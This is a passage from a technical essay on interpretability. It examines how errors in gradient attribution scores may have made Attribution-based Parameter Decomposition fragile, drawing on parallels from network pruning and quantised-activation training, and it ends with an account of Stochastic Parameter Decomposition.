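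Gradient scores also introduce jumps. Suppose we start again from the correct decomposition of the two-weight model, and the second input's $x_1$ rises from 0.289 to 0.291. A's ReLU switches on, and A's score jumps from 0 to 0.206, above B's 0.141. A replaces B as the selected component, and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.04, although the target model's first output has risen by only 0.001.

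Averaging the loss over a batch makes these jumps smaller. In a batch of 2,048 inputs, a swap on one input changes the average loss by only a 2,048th of the jump on that input. If the swaps happen at different moments on different inputs, the average loss may look fairly smooth. It jumps sharply only when swaps happen on many inputs at once, which could happen when an update to one component shifts its scores across the whole batch. Averaging doesn't cancel a consistent ranking error, because the error pushes in the same direction on every input it affects.

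Exact ablation scores would remove the ranking errors that come from the linear approximation, but a hard cut-off would still produce jumps and exclude unselected components from the minimality loss. SPD dropped the gradient scores, the hard cut-off and the simplicity loss together, so we cannot tell from its better performance which of them harmed training.

### Penalising the scores directly

APD's first version had no top-k selection. It treated the scores as quantities to reduce, with a minimality loss of

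$$\mathcal L_{\text{min}}(x)=\sum_c|A_c(x)|^p,\qquad p\le1$$

This is an $L_p$ penalty. With an exponent below 1, the penalty is lower when one component has a large score than when two components split it. At $p=0.9$, a single score of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two scores of 0.5 give a total of 1.07. The simplicity loss also changes, multiplying each component's penalty for rank by $|A_c(x)|^p$. The faithfulness loss stays the same.

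There is no cut-off, so the loss doesn't jump when components change rank. But there is also no sparse forward pass in these losses, and so no check that low-scoring components can really be removed. Training can reduce a score in ways that leave the ablation effect intact. Consider a constructed model with two weights, $u=1$ and $v=1$, and an output of 0.9:

$$f=u-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-0.9)$$

The gradient is 1 for $u$ and −1 for $v$. One decomposition of the model puts each weight in its own component. Another splits each weight equally between two components.

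| Decomposition | Gradient scores | Drop in output when each component is removed | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per component | 1 and 1 | 1.0 and −0.1 | 2 |
| Half of each weight per component | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 |

In the second decomposition, the two halves of each component cancel to first order, so both scores are zero. Removing either component still lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5, because the ReLU stops responding once $v$ falls below 0.9. The faithfulness loss and the minimality penalty are both zero, and the simplicity penalty is also zero because it is multiplied by the scores. Training has therefore reached the lowest possible loss, even though both components matter despite their zero scores. In the top-k version with $k = 1$, the sparse forward pass would output 0.5 instead of 0.9, so the problem would show up as a squared error of 0.16.

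This example uses the target model's gradients. Using the component model's gradients would create another loophole, because a component that already saturates a sigmoid gets a lower score as it grows stronger. The penalty would therefore push an important component to grow even stronger, and only the faithfulness loss would counteract this.

Braun and colleagues did not explore the penalty version thoroughly. Their early attempts worked less well than top-k selection "for unknown reasons", and they did not test whether training had found loopholes of this kind.

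## Experiments on pruning and on networks with quantised activations

Bushnaq and colleagues' argument lacks an experiment, but researchers in two other areas have run ones close to what it needs. In network pruning, a regular pattern in gradient scores can cause a whole layer to be removed. Networks with quantised activations are trained using a made-up derivative, and a poor choice of derivative can drive the weights away from a good solution.

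### A conservation law for gradient scores

Pruning at initialisation deletes most of a network's weights before training starts. A typical method scores every weight, ranks them all in one list and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. SNIP, for example, scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss and taking the absolute value, much as Mozer and Smolensky did for units. GraSP also uses second derivatives.

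Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, studied scores of the form

$$S(\theta_i)=\theta_i\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta_i}$$

where $R$ is any single number computed from the outputs, such as the loss. They proved that the scores of the weights entering a hidden ReLU unit have the same total as the scores of the weights leaving it.

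Suppose a unit receives the inputs 1 and 2 through weights of 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 4, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Four outgoing weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 turn this into 2, 2, 4 and 4, and $R$ is their sum, 12. The gradient of $R$ with respect to each outgoing weight is 4. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives outgoing scores of 2, 2, 4 and 4, which add up to 12. Raising the unit's output by 1 raises $R$ by 3, so the first incoming weight has a gradient of $3\cdot1=3$ and a score of $3\cdot2=6$. The second has a gradient of $3\cdot2=6$ and a score of $6\cdot1=6$. The incoming scores also add up to 12.

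In general, if $z$ is the unit's weighted sum and $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is its output,

$$\sum_{\text{in}}S=\frac{\partial R}{\partial z}\,z=\frac{\partial R}{\partial h}\,h=\sum_{\text{out}}S$$

The middle step holds because $h=z$ when the ReLU is on, and both sides are zero when it is off. A bias counts as one more incoming weight. Applying the rule to each unit shows that every layer has the same total score in a simple network without biases. Euler's theorem gave the same result for the network's output, where each layer's attribution was $f(\theta)$.

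So a layer's average score is inversely proportional to its number of weights. In the example, the two incoming weights average 6 and the four outgoing weights average 3. Deleting any one of the six weights lowers $R$ by exactly its score, so exact single ablations would give the same ranking. The damage this pattern causes can therefore occur even when the first-order estimate is exact.

### Layer collapse

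Suppose a network has one layer of 100 weights and another of 10,000. If all the weights within a layer have equal scores, each weight in the large layer scores a hundredth as much as each weight in the small one. Deleting the 10,000 lowest-scoring weights then removes the whole large layer, so no signal passes through and the network cannot learn. This failure, called layer collapse, happens here at a compression ratio (original weights divided by remaining weights) of 101, although keeping one weight per layer would allow a ratio of 5,050.

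Tanaka and colleagues tested which layers pruning empties first in VGG-19, an image-recognition network, configured for ImageNet. SNIP and GraSP first emptied the layer with the most weights. Random deletion emptied the smallest layer first, and deleting the weights of smallest magnitude emptied the widest layers first, so pruning without gradient scores can also cause collapse. *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar case in a network whose units exchange pulses. Ranking by magnitude stripped the deepest one or two layers while leaving the early ones almost intact, and accuracy collapsed immediately. Removing the same share of weights from every layer does not solve the problem because, as *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) points out, it leaves very few weights in a tiny layer.

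Deleting a few weights at a time and recalculating the scores after each cut does help. As the large layer shrinks, fewer weights share its total score, so their scores rise relative to those in other layers. Once the large layer in the example has lost 5,000 weights, the gap between the two layers falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 50. It disappears when both layers have 100 weights. Tanaka and colleagues prove that this procedure never empties a layer unnecessarily if the scores are positive and obey the conservation law, and if each cut removes less total score than one layer holds. They suspect that a similar mechanism protects magnitude pruning when it alternates with rounds of training, because gradient descent with very small steps changes the sum of squared weights at the same rate in every layer of a simple network.

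Their own method, SynFlow, meets the conditions by design. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones and uses the sum of the outputs as $R$. This makes every score positive and requires no data. SynFlow prunes in 100 rounds, each of which keeps about 91 per cent of the remaining weights when the target compression ratio is 10,000.

The main experiment compared five methods on 12 combinations of network (VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-18) and image dataset (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet). Compression ratios ran from 1 to 10,000, with three runs at each setting. SynFlow gave the highest accuracy at ratios above about 32. At lower ratios SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better, but as compression increased, both lost accuracy suddenly when a layer collapsed. Recomputing SNIP's scores repeatedly delayed the collapse in VGG-16 but didn't prevent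 it. One possible reason is that SNIP takes absolute values, so positive and negative scores no longer cancel and the exact law doesn't apply.

Batch normalisation also violates the conservation law. It rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying all the unit's incoming weights by a constant has no effect. The scores of those weights must therefore add up to zero. Tanaka and colleagues still found the same inverse relation between layer size and average score when they applied SNIP and GraSP to a VGG-19 with batch normalisation.

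### Which weights, or how many per layer?

In a 2020 follow-up study, Frankle and colleagues questioned whether these methods identify important weights. Shuffling the surviving connections within each layer, or giving them new random values, hardly affected the trained network's accuracy. This suggests that the number of weights kept in each layer matters more than which ones they are. Tanaka and colleagues replied that SynFlow's purpose is to set those numbers. They cited another of Frankle's tests, in which deleting the highest-scoring weights first immediately ruined SynFlow's results, but had a moderate effect on SNIP's and no noticeable effect on GraSP's.

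Later work supports SynFlow mainly at extreme compression. *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025) introduces a competing score and tests it on an untrained VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. The new score beat SynFlow by an average of 1.21 per cent at compression ratios up to 100, but trailed it by 2.74 per cent at higher ratios. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports better results from scores updated during training, since scores fixed at the start cannot reflect later changes in the weights' importance.

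*Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) found that SNIP and SynFlow both did consistently worse than its own method on trained networks. It notes that pruning the largest layers first helps to avoid collapse, but that a large layer does not always contain more redundant weights. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) attributes most of the accuracy lost in pruning to activations in the final layers becoming almost constant, so that the network can no longer distinguish between inputs. After a repair that restores the variation, plain magnitude pruning outperformed methods with more elaborate scores, so choosing the wrong weights may not be the main problem in trained networks.

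APD also ranks many components in one list, which puts widely shared work at a disadvantage. If 100 components each do an equal share of a job, each scores a hundredth of what a single component doing the whole job would score, and all 100 can miss the cut-off. Rescoring helps in pruning because each round computes its gradients in the smaller network, which raises the remaining weights' relative scores. It would not help in APD, which normally takes its gradients from the intact target model, so dropping some components does not raise the others' scores. However, a component that APD leaves out on one step can still be selected on the next, whereas a deleted weight never returns. The pruning methods tested here also select once, or at most 100 times, before training begins, so they cannot show how selection on every step changes the components being selected.

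### A stand-in derivative for a step function

Networks with quantised activations are a closer parallel, because every training step relies on a faulty signal. Quantising means rounding numbers to a few allowed levels, which saves memory and computation. The simplest quantised activation is a step function that outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary gradients cannot train the weights that feed it.

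The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by using the step function in the forward pass and the derivative of another function in the backward pass. For example, suppose a weight of 0.25 multiplies an input of 1, and the product goes into a step function whose target output is 0. The step function outputs 1, and its true derivative is 0, so the weight would never change. If the backward pass treats the step function as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, a squared-error loss of $\tfrac12(\text{output}-\text{target})^2$ gives a gradient of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls to 0.15, 0.05 and then −0.05, when the output becomes 0 and training stops.

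Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, compared three stand-ins. The identity always has a derivative of 1. The ReLU has a derivative of 1 only for positive inputs, and the clipped ReLU only for inputs between 0 and 1. For their theory they used a small network with the output

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma(\mathbf z_i\cdot\mathbf w)$$

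where $\sigma$ is the step function, $\mathbf z_1,\dots,\mathbf z_m$ are patches of the input, $\mathbf w$ is a set of weights shared by all patches and the $v_i$ are output weights. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution. A network of the same form, with fixed weights $\mathbf w^*$ and $\mathbf v^*$, supplies the correct answers.

The loss on any single input is flat almost everywhere in $\mathbf w$, but its average over all possible inputs is smooth, because turning $\mathbf w$ slightly changes the output on only a small share of inputs. Yin and colleagues prove that with either ReLU stand-in, the average made-up gradient never points against the true gradient of this average loss. If the step size is small enough and $\mathbf w$ stays away from zero, the average loss falls at every step and training converges to a minimum or a saddle point (where the gradient is zero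 but the loss still falls in some directions).

The identity stand-in also never points against the true gradient of $\mathbf w$, but it need not shrink to zero at a minimum. With two patches and correct output weights of 1 and 0, there is a poor local minimum where $\mathbf w$ points in exactly the wrong direction and the output weights are $-\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$. The average loss there is 0.167, compared with 0 at the correct solution. The ReLU stand-in gives a gradient of zero at this minimum, but the identity gives one of length 0.089, so training cannot settle there. Near the minimum, the downhill progress from each step shrinks to zero but the overshoot does not, so the loss begins to rise. Ajalloeian and Stich's results also depend on whether the bias disappears where the true gradient does.

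The theorem establishes instability only at poor minima, and leaving those might be desirable. At the correct weights of this small network, the average identity gradient is zero. The evidence that a stand-in can ruin a good solution comes from experiments on larger networks.

### Training driven away from a good solution

Yin and colleagues trained three image-recognition networks with activations quantised to 2 bits (4 levels) or 4 bits (16 levels), leaving the weights at full precision. They trained LeNet-5 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Each run started from a trained full-precision network. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out images.

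| Network | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2 | 98.49 | 99.24 | 99.23 |
| LeNet-5 | 4 | 98.98 | 99.32 | 99.24 |
| VGG-11 | 2 | 86.58 | 88.69 | 90.92 |
| VGG-11 | 4 | 90.19 | 92.01 | 92.08 |
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 46.52 | 48.05 | 88.39 |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 54.16 | 86.59 | 91.24 |

The choice hardly matters in LeNet-5 but is decisive in ResNet-20. The quantised activation is flat below zero and above its top level, and only the clipped ReLU is also flat in both regions.

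Yin and colleagues tested whether training with the identity would stay at a good solution if it started there, since the low accuracy of the identity runs could have meant that they never came near one. They took the 4-bit ResNet-20 solutions that the two ReLU stand-ins had found and continued training with the identity, using the same loss function and a step size of only 0.00001. Within 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the training loss and the error on held-out pictures had both risen significantly. After 200 more epochs at normal step sizes, training ended at a much worse minimum. Training with the ReLU stand-in also drifted away from the 2-bit solution that the clipped ReLU had found, though more slowly.

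This supports one part of Bushnaq and colleagues' argument, namely that an error with a persistent direction can undo a good solution even when the steps are tiny. However, the straight-through estimator doesn't rank anything. Its error enters the gradient directly, whereas an error in APD's scores affects training only through the choice of components.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A stand-in that suits one kind of data may fail on another. In *Beyond Discreteness*, Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) studied the ReLU stand-in in a two-layer network whose first-layer weights and activations both take only two values. They prove that training finds the correct weights when the inputs are normally distributed and there are enough examples. Training often failed when the inputs were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and more examples did not help, as expected of a systematic error. Subtracting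 the mean and dividing by the standard deviation improved the results markedly. The same kind of normalisation raised training accuracy from about 30 per cent to about 96 per cent in a two-valued network trained on MNIST.

Jeong and colleagues also prove that when the training answers contain noise, the weights repeatedly reach the correct solution and leave it. Training stores a continuous copy of each weight and rounds it for the forward pass. At the correct rounded weights, the noise still produces a nonzero gradient, so the continuous copies drift until one of them changes sign. They regard this movement as useful, because a method that stored only the rounded weights would get stuck once its steps became too small to change any of them.

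Even the identity stand-in is sound in some settings. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) considers a sufficiently wide two-layer classifier with fixed output weights, first-layer weights that start at zero, and a loss that penalises answers below a set margin. Training with the identity then follows an exact (sub)gradient of a different loss, which is convex and so has no poor local minima. The mismatch remains a concern at very low precision. *StableQAT* (2026) attributes biased and unstable updates to it, and *Q-MINO* (2026) describes it as potentially severe at 4 and 2 bits, though both make the point to motivate a new method.

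The bias can even help when the weights, rather than the activations, are quantised. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (Li, Ma and Cui, 2026) analyses training that computes the gradient at the rounded weights and applies it to the continuous copies. Suppose the loss is flat for weights between −0.7 and 0.7 and equals $\tfrac12(|w|-0.7)^2$ outside that range, and that weights are rounded to the nearest whole number. A continuous weight of 0.6 has a gradient of zero, so ordinary training leaves it there, but it rounds to 1, where the loss is higher. The gradient at 1 is 0.3, so with a step size of 0.1, four steps bring the continuous weight down to 0.48, which rounds to 0, back in the flat region.

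Li and colleagues prove that this recovery happens under assumptions about the shape of the loss and the coarseness of the rounding. They find matching behaviour in ResNets, a small image transformer and a language model with 213 million weights, although they ran the language model only once. Training the image networks for the same amount at full precision and then rounding did not close the gap.

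## Toy models decomposed by gradient attribution

Judging whether errors in the attribution scores damaged APD requires looking at its training runs. Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew, so they could compare the trained components with the expected ones. APD came close to the expected components in every network, but only after a lot of tuning, and its developers have given different explanations for its fragility.

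All of these networks use ReLUs, and none contains a softmax or a sigmoid. A saturated softmax, which Braun and colleagues gave as an example of where attributions are inaccurate, therefore cannot have caused any errors here. Thresholds, redundancy and components that span several matrices still could have.

### Features in superposition

The smallest target model is the five-feature network from the threshold example. A larger version stores 40 features in ten dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. In both models, each feature is active with probability 0.05 and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 1.

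The expected components are again the columns of the weight matrix $W$, one per feature. If only feature 3 is on, the network needs only column 3. Standard matrix factorisations cannot find these components. Singular value decomposition, for example, finds at most two components in the small model and ten in the large one.

Two measures compare the trained components with the columns of $W$. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) checks direction, and the mean L2 ratio (ML2R) checks length:

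$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_c\,\cos(P_{c,j},W_j),\qquad \mathrm{ML2R}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\|P_{c(j),j}\|}{\|W_j\|}$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, $W_j$ is column $j$ of the target model, and $P_{c,j}$ is column $j$ of component $c$. The component whose column $j$ has the highest cosine with $W_j$ is $c(j)$. A cosine of 1 means the two columns point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If $W_j$ is $(3,4)$ and column $j$ of the best component is $(2.7,3.6)$, the cosine is 1 and the length ratio is 0.9.

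| Target model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The cosines correspond to angles of about 4 and 5 degrees, so the directions are nearly right. The columns are about 11 and 7 per cent too short.

Neither measure can detect a component that contains several columns of $W$, because both are computed one column at a time. If a single component contained the whole of $W$ and all the others were zero, both measures would equal 1, although APD would have separated nothing. The evidence of separation in the small model comes from plots of the individual components, each of which shows one main column.

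The sum of the components still matches $W$, so the missing length must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect a conflict between the minimality loss and the simplicity loss. They also think components pick up small parts of each other's columns to reproduce the interference in the target model's outputs.

The simplicity loss can shrink components even when every attribution score is exact. Suppose a component should supply a weight of 1, the minimality loss is $(1-w)^2$ and the simplicity loss is $0.2w$. Their sum is lowest at $w=0.9$. The remaining 0.1 can move to a component that APD does not select on this input. There it adds nothing to the minimality or simplicity loss, and the faithfulness loss stays at zero. Bushnaq and colleagues count this shrinkage as a separate reason for APD's fragility, because it puts the simplicity loss in conflict with the faithfulness loss.

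APD was difficult to train on both models. For the 40-feature model, Braun and colleagues started with 50 components so that ten could become inactive. In the interview with Filan, Sharkey described the larger model as easier to tune but "still pretty hard". He recalled that when the number of components was slightly wrong, APD sometimes missed a few features and sometimes failed altogether.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

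The next target model seems to compute more functions than it has neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each nonzero with a probability of 0.01. A fixed random matrix spreads them over a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its results to it, and the transpose of the random matrix turns the stream into 100 outputs. Training teaches the network to produce

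$$y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

The residual stream already carries $x_i$ to output $i$, with some noise, so the neurons have to supply the 100 ReLU functions. They could compute 50 of them exactly, one per neuron, and ignore the rest. The trained network has a lower error than that because it spreads each function over several neurons, but it is still inaccurate. For example, when input 42 is 1, the output is about 1.6 instead of 2.

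Braun and colleagues decomposed only the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights. They expected 100 components, one per function, and trained 130. To check a component, they calculated each neuron's contribution to a function by multiplying how strongly input $i$ affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects output $i$. For example, a neuron with strengths of 0.5 and 0.8 contributes 0.4. For each function, they found a component that used the same neurons as the target model, but with smaller contributions.

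They also tested the components by removing half of them at random. In some runs they kept the components for the active inputs, and in others they always removed them. With input 42 set to 1, removing unrelated components barely changed the output over 10,000 samples, while removing component 42 along with others changed it a lot. This test does not use gradients and removes many components together, so it is good evidence that most components had specialised.

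On ordinary inputs, however, the errors formed two clusters in both kinds of run. Braun and colleagues traced this to components that partly perform a second function. Removing such a component does harm when the second function is in use, even if its main function is idle.

Later work raised doubts about the expected answer itself. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports that the target model's advantage depends on the noisy residual stream, which mixes the inputs. The advantage grows with the amount of mixing and disappears without it. The network may therefore not be computing 100 separate ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

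Based on SPD's results, Bushnaq and colleagues now think that APD was wrong to split the outgoing weights into about 100 components. They regard these weights as one component of rank 50 that the network uses for every function, and they blame the split on a poorly chosen $k$. If they are right, APD's components closely matched an expectation that was itself partly mistaken. Tuning could have helped produce this match, since Sharkey told Filan that the team searched for values of $k$ that produced the known mechanisms.

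### The same task over two layers

Braun and colleagues then split the 50 neurons into two layers of 25. The task stayed the same, so they again expected 100 components, but each now had to include weights from both layers. They trained 200 components, allowing for 100 to die.

APD found components that used the right neurons in both layers, and the removal test gave similar results. But more components performed two functions than in the one-layer model.

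Double counting could have contributed to this. In the one-layer model, every component contains both the incoming and the outgoing weights of its neurons. When only one feature is active, its component therefore scores about twice its ablation effect, but all the components share this error, so their order should hardly change. With two layers, any part of the output that passes through both sets of neurons depends on four weight matrices, so the score counts it four times. This inflates the scores of components that use this route more, relative to the others.

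The runs do not show whether this happened, because several settings changed along with the number of layers. The two-layer run had 10,000 training steps instead of 40,000, more components, and different weights on the minimality and simplicity losses. Any of these could have affected how many functions shared a component.

APD did worse on harder variants. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it struggled on models with more than two layers, which they explain by its sensitivity to settings. It also failed on a superposition model with an identity matrix inserted between the compression and the recovery. Every active feature uses that matrix, so the correct decomposition needs a shared component as well as components that each serve one feature.

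### Too many places or too few

For the 100-function model, $k=1$ would provide too few places for the active features in about half of all batches. It matches the average of one active feature per input, but the number of active features in a batch of 2,048 inputs varies around its mean of 2,048 with a standard deviation of 45.

Braun and colleagues chose $k=1.28$ so that this would almost never happen. They justify this value using a batch size of 256, for which it leaves a margin of 4.5 standard deviations. But their training details list a batch size of 2,048, for which $k=1.07$ would have left a margin of three standard deviations. With $k=1.28$, an average batch of that size has 573 more places than active features.

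The surplus leads APD to select a second component on many inputs with only one active feature, and the two components come to share the function. When Braun and colleagues then allowed only one component per input, a sizeable minority of functions had large errors. Training with $k=1$ reduced the number of functions split between components, but more components then fully performed two functions. Braun and colleagues' explanation is that when two features are active and only one component can run, training favours a component that learns both functions.

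That explanation may be incomplete. About half of the active features are negative, and for these $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ is zero, so the neurons ideally contribute nothing. The positive features in a batch of 2,048 inputs therefore need only about 1,024 places, and even $k=1$ provides 2,048. Noise from negative features could still cause a shortage if it takes up many places. Ranking errors could also give places to the wrong components, but Braun and colleagues did not report which components were selected on which inputs.

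Another run with the two-layer model kept the gradient scores but limited each component to rank one in every weight matrix. Components then no longer performed two complete functions, but this is little evidence about the cause of the merging, because a rank-one matrix cannot hold two such functions. The limit also almost eliminated the splitting of functions between components, even at $k=1.28$. This improvement is more informative, because two rank-one components can still share a function. It shows that gradient scores were good enough for a nearly clean decomposition once the components had less freedom.

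Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the team developed APD, also reported in its announcement of the method that restricting rank tended to make training more stable. It called the optimisation "painfully brittle" and suspected that top-k selection caused mixed mechanisms.

### The hand-coded gated network

Braun and colleagues set the weights of the last target model by hand. Its inputs are a number $x$ between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.05. Each bit switches on its own function of $x$, made of a cosine wave, a sine wave and a constant, and the output is the sum of the functions that are on. Each function has its own ten ReLU neurons, usually spread over two layers, which approximate it with straight segments.

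The correct decomposition is therefore clearer than in the trained models. There should be four components, each containing the weights of one function's neurons.

APD had particular difficulty with this network. Small changes in the settings caused large divergences, and Braun and colleagues say they hand-picked the published result from many runs with different numbers of layers and functions. In that result, the sparse forward pass reproduces the four functions almost perfectly, but the weights are not all correct. Most of each component's weights belong to one function, but some components have weights where the target model has none, and two of them lack outgoing weights that ended up in other components.

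Braun and colleagues suggest two causes. The trained weights may differ from those set by hand, and so could be harder to decompose. The simplicity loss may also penalise a component too heavily for having just a few weights in a layer.

Sharkey gave a different reason. He told Filan that the network "gave us a lot of grief" and "didn't play nice with the method" because APD uses gradient-based attributions. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that the gradients worked poorly because the network was handcrafted. The two remarks are consistent if gradient estimates are especially poor for hand-set gates.

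A constructed neuron shows how that could happen. Let its output be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+10\alpha-12)$$

where $\alpha$ is the control bit, and let its outgoing weight be 1. With $\alpha=0$ the neuron is always off. With $\alpha=1$ and $x=4$ it outputs 2, and removing its three weights lowers the output by 2. The gradient score adds 4 for the weight on $x$, 10 for the weight on the control bit and 2 for the outgoing weight, which makes 16. At $x=2.1$, the true effect is 0.1 and the score is 12.2, or 122 times too high. The error is so large because APD does not decompose biases. The −12 stays in place during an ablation, so the ReLU switches off long before the weights reach zero.

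Yet an error of this size need not change which component APD selects. When only one bit is on, the neurons of the other three functions are off, and in a correct decomposition their components score zero by either method. Two or more bits are on in 1.4 per cent of inputs. Braun and colleagues also allowed 2,217 selections per batch of 10,000 inputs, which is enough to cover the batch's roughly 2,000 active bits. The inflated scores could do more damage early in training, when each component is still a mixture of several functions.

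### A check with real ablations

In earlier versions of the method, the developers calculated the scores by ablating components one at a time instead of using gradients. They wrote in a reply to a reader below Apollo Research's announcement that they "didn't notice much of a difference". They had done this mostly on the hand-coded network, the same one for which Sharkey blamed gradients.

If the linear approximation had been the main problem there, using exact ablation effects should have helped, so the check counts against Sharkey's explanation. It also agrees with the calculation above, in which gradients and ablations select the same component despite very different scores. The check is stronger evidence than Sharkey's recollection because the team changed the scores, and he said in the interview that he had not looked at the network for some time.

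The check is still weak evidence. The reply gives no numbers and leaves out how many runs the team compared and how closely the early versions resembled the published method. The check also does not extend to other architectures, and the developers added that pure gradients would probably not suffice for those or for larger models. They planned to use integrated gradients or, more likely, trained masks.

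Single ablations are also no better than gradients at detecting redundancy. If the hand-coded network was difficult because single-component scores are a poor guide to the best combination, both methods would fail in similar ways and the team would see little difference between them. The check can therefore show that the linear approximation is not the problem in this network, but it can't show that attribution scores are reliable in general.

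### Rival causes of the fragility

The settings that worked differed widely between models. In the table, the weights on the minimality and simplicity losses are relative to the weight on the faithfulness loss.

| Target model | Average active features | $k$ | Minimality weight | Simplicity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
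| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 |
| Hand-coded, 4 functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 50 | 50 |

The best $k$ varies relative to the average number of active features. It is half that number in the 40-feature model and 28 per cent above it in the 100-function models. Someone who did not know the mechanisms in advance would have had no clear way to choose $k$.

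Braun and colleagues say that many of the differences in settings did not come from systematic tests and that more uniform settings would probably work as well. They found that the learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of steps usually mattered little, while the loss weights had a significant influence and $k$ had a smaller one. Bushnaq and colleagues put more emphasis on $k$, describing APD's results as very sensitive to it.

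Interference between vectors in low-dimensional spaces probably explains part of the trouble. Sharkey told Filan that vectors interfere with each other when training moves them around in a plane. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.61 with one another, while for 40 directions in ten dimensions it can be as low as 0.28. Braun and colleagues also had fewer problems with settings in their larger toy models, as expected if interference was responsible.

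Interference can itself cause ranking errors, as in the earlier example where two active features gave the highest gradient score to a third, absent one. Such errors need at least two active features, which occur together in 2 per cent of inputs to the five-feature model and 60 per cent of inputs to the 40-feature model. The larger model was nevertheless easier to train, which is some evidence that these errors were not the main source of fragility. This evidence is not decisive, because the larger model's features overlap less and each error may be smaller.

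The simplicity loss can cause problems even when attributions are exact. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* applies APD to an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. It notes that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the simplicity loss, and reports that APD seems to behave better in some circumstances after correcting for this. Gradient attributions are exact for any linear map, so more accurate attributions cannot explain the improvement.

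Of the published results, only the five-feature model depended on how the team calculated the scores. It needed gradients from the component model. The choice of scores can therefore determine whether a run succeeds, but this result does not show that more accurate scores helped. Both versions of the scores are first-order estimates, and the benefit must have come from the part of training when the components did not yet add up to the target model.

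The runs show that gradient scores can lead to nearly correct components in small ReLU networks, given well-chosen settings. It is unclear whether errors in the scores caused the failures, because no reported experiment changed only the accuracy of the scores. An experiment could test this with pairs of runs that share the same initial components, data, $k$ and losses, using gradient scores in one run and ablation effects in the other. Ablation takes little more compute than gradients in networks this small, so the test would have been practical.

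## Decomposition methods that learn importance by ablation

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), the successor to APD, scores importance with a small neural network instead of a fixed formula. The network predicts how far each piece of the weights can shrink on a given input without affecting the output. Training then shrinks the pieces at random within those limits and uses the resulting errors to correct the predictions. SPD did better than APD on the toy models where its developers tried both, but the methods differ in so many ways that the improvement is weak evidence against gradient attributions in particular.

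### How SPD works

Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix $W$ into $C$ subcomponents, each the product of a column vector $U_c$ and a row vector $V_c^\top$:

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_cV_c^\top$$

$V_c$ determines which incoming activations the subcomponent responds to, and $U_c$ determines what it adds to the output. If $V_c$ is $(1,2)$ and the incoming activations are $(3,1)$, the response is $1\cdot3+2\cdot1=5$, and the subcomponent adds $5U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which superposition requires. Subcomponents also take much less memory than full parameter components. In the one-layer model with 100 functions, each subcomponent has 1,050 numbers, compared with 100,000 for a full parameter component.

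Each training step first runs the target model to get the correct outputs and the activations entering each matrix. Each subcomponent has its own tiny network, usually with one hidden layer of 16 neurons. This network takes the subcomponent's response, a single number, and predicts the subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$. A value of 0 means removing any share of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means all of it must stay.

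SPD then draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

The mask is equally likely to fall anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. The network runs with the masked weights, $\sum_c m_cU_cV_c^\top$, and the main loss measures how far its output is from the target model's. Because these runs are noisy, SPD also makes runs that mask only one matrix at a time. The total loss is

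$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{faith}}+\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{all masked}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{one masked}}+\beta_3\sum_c g_c^{\,p}$$

The faithfulness loss again keeps the sum of the pieces close to the target weights. The last term penalises importance, because without it training could set every $g_c$ to 1 and never remove anything.

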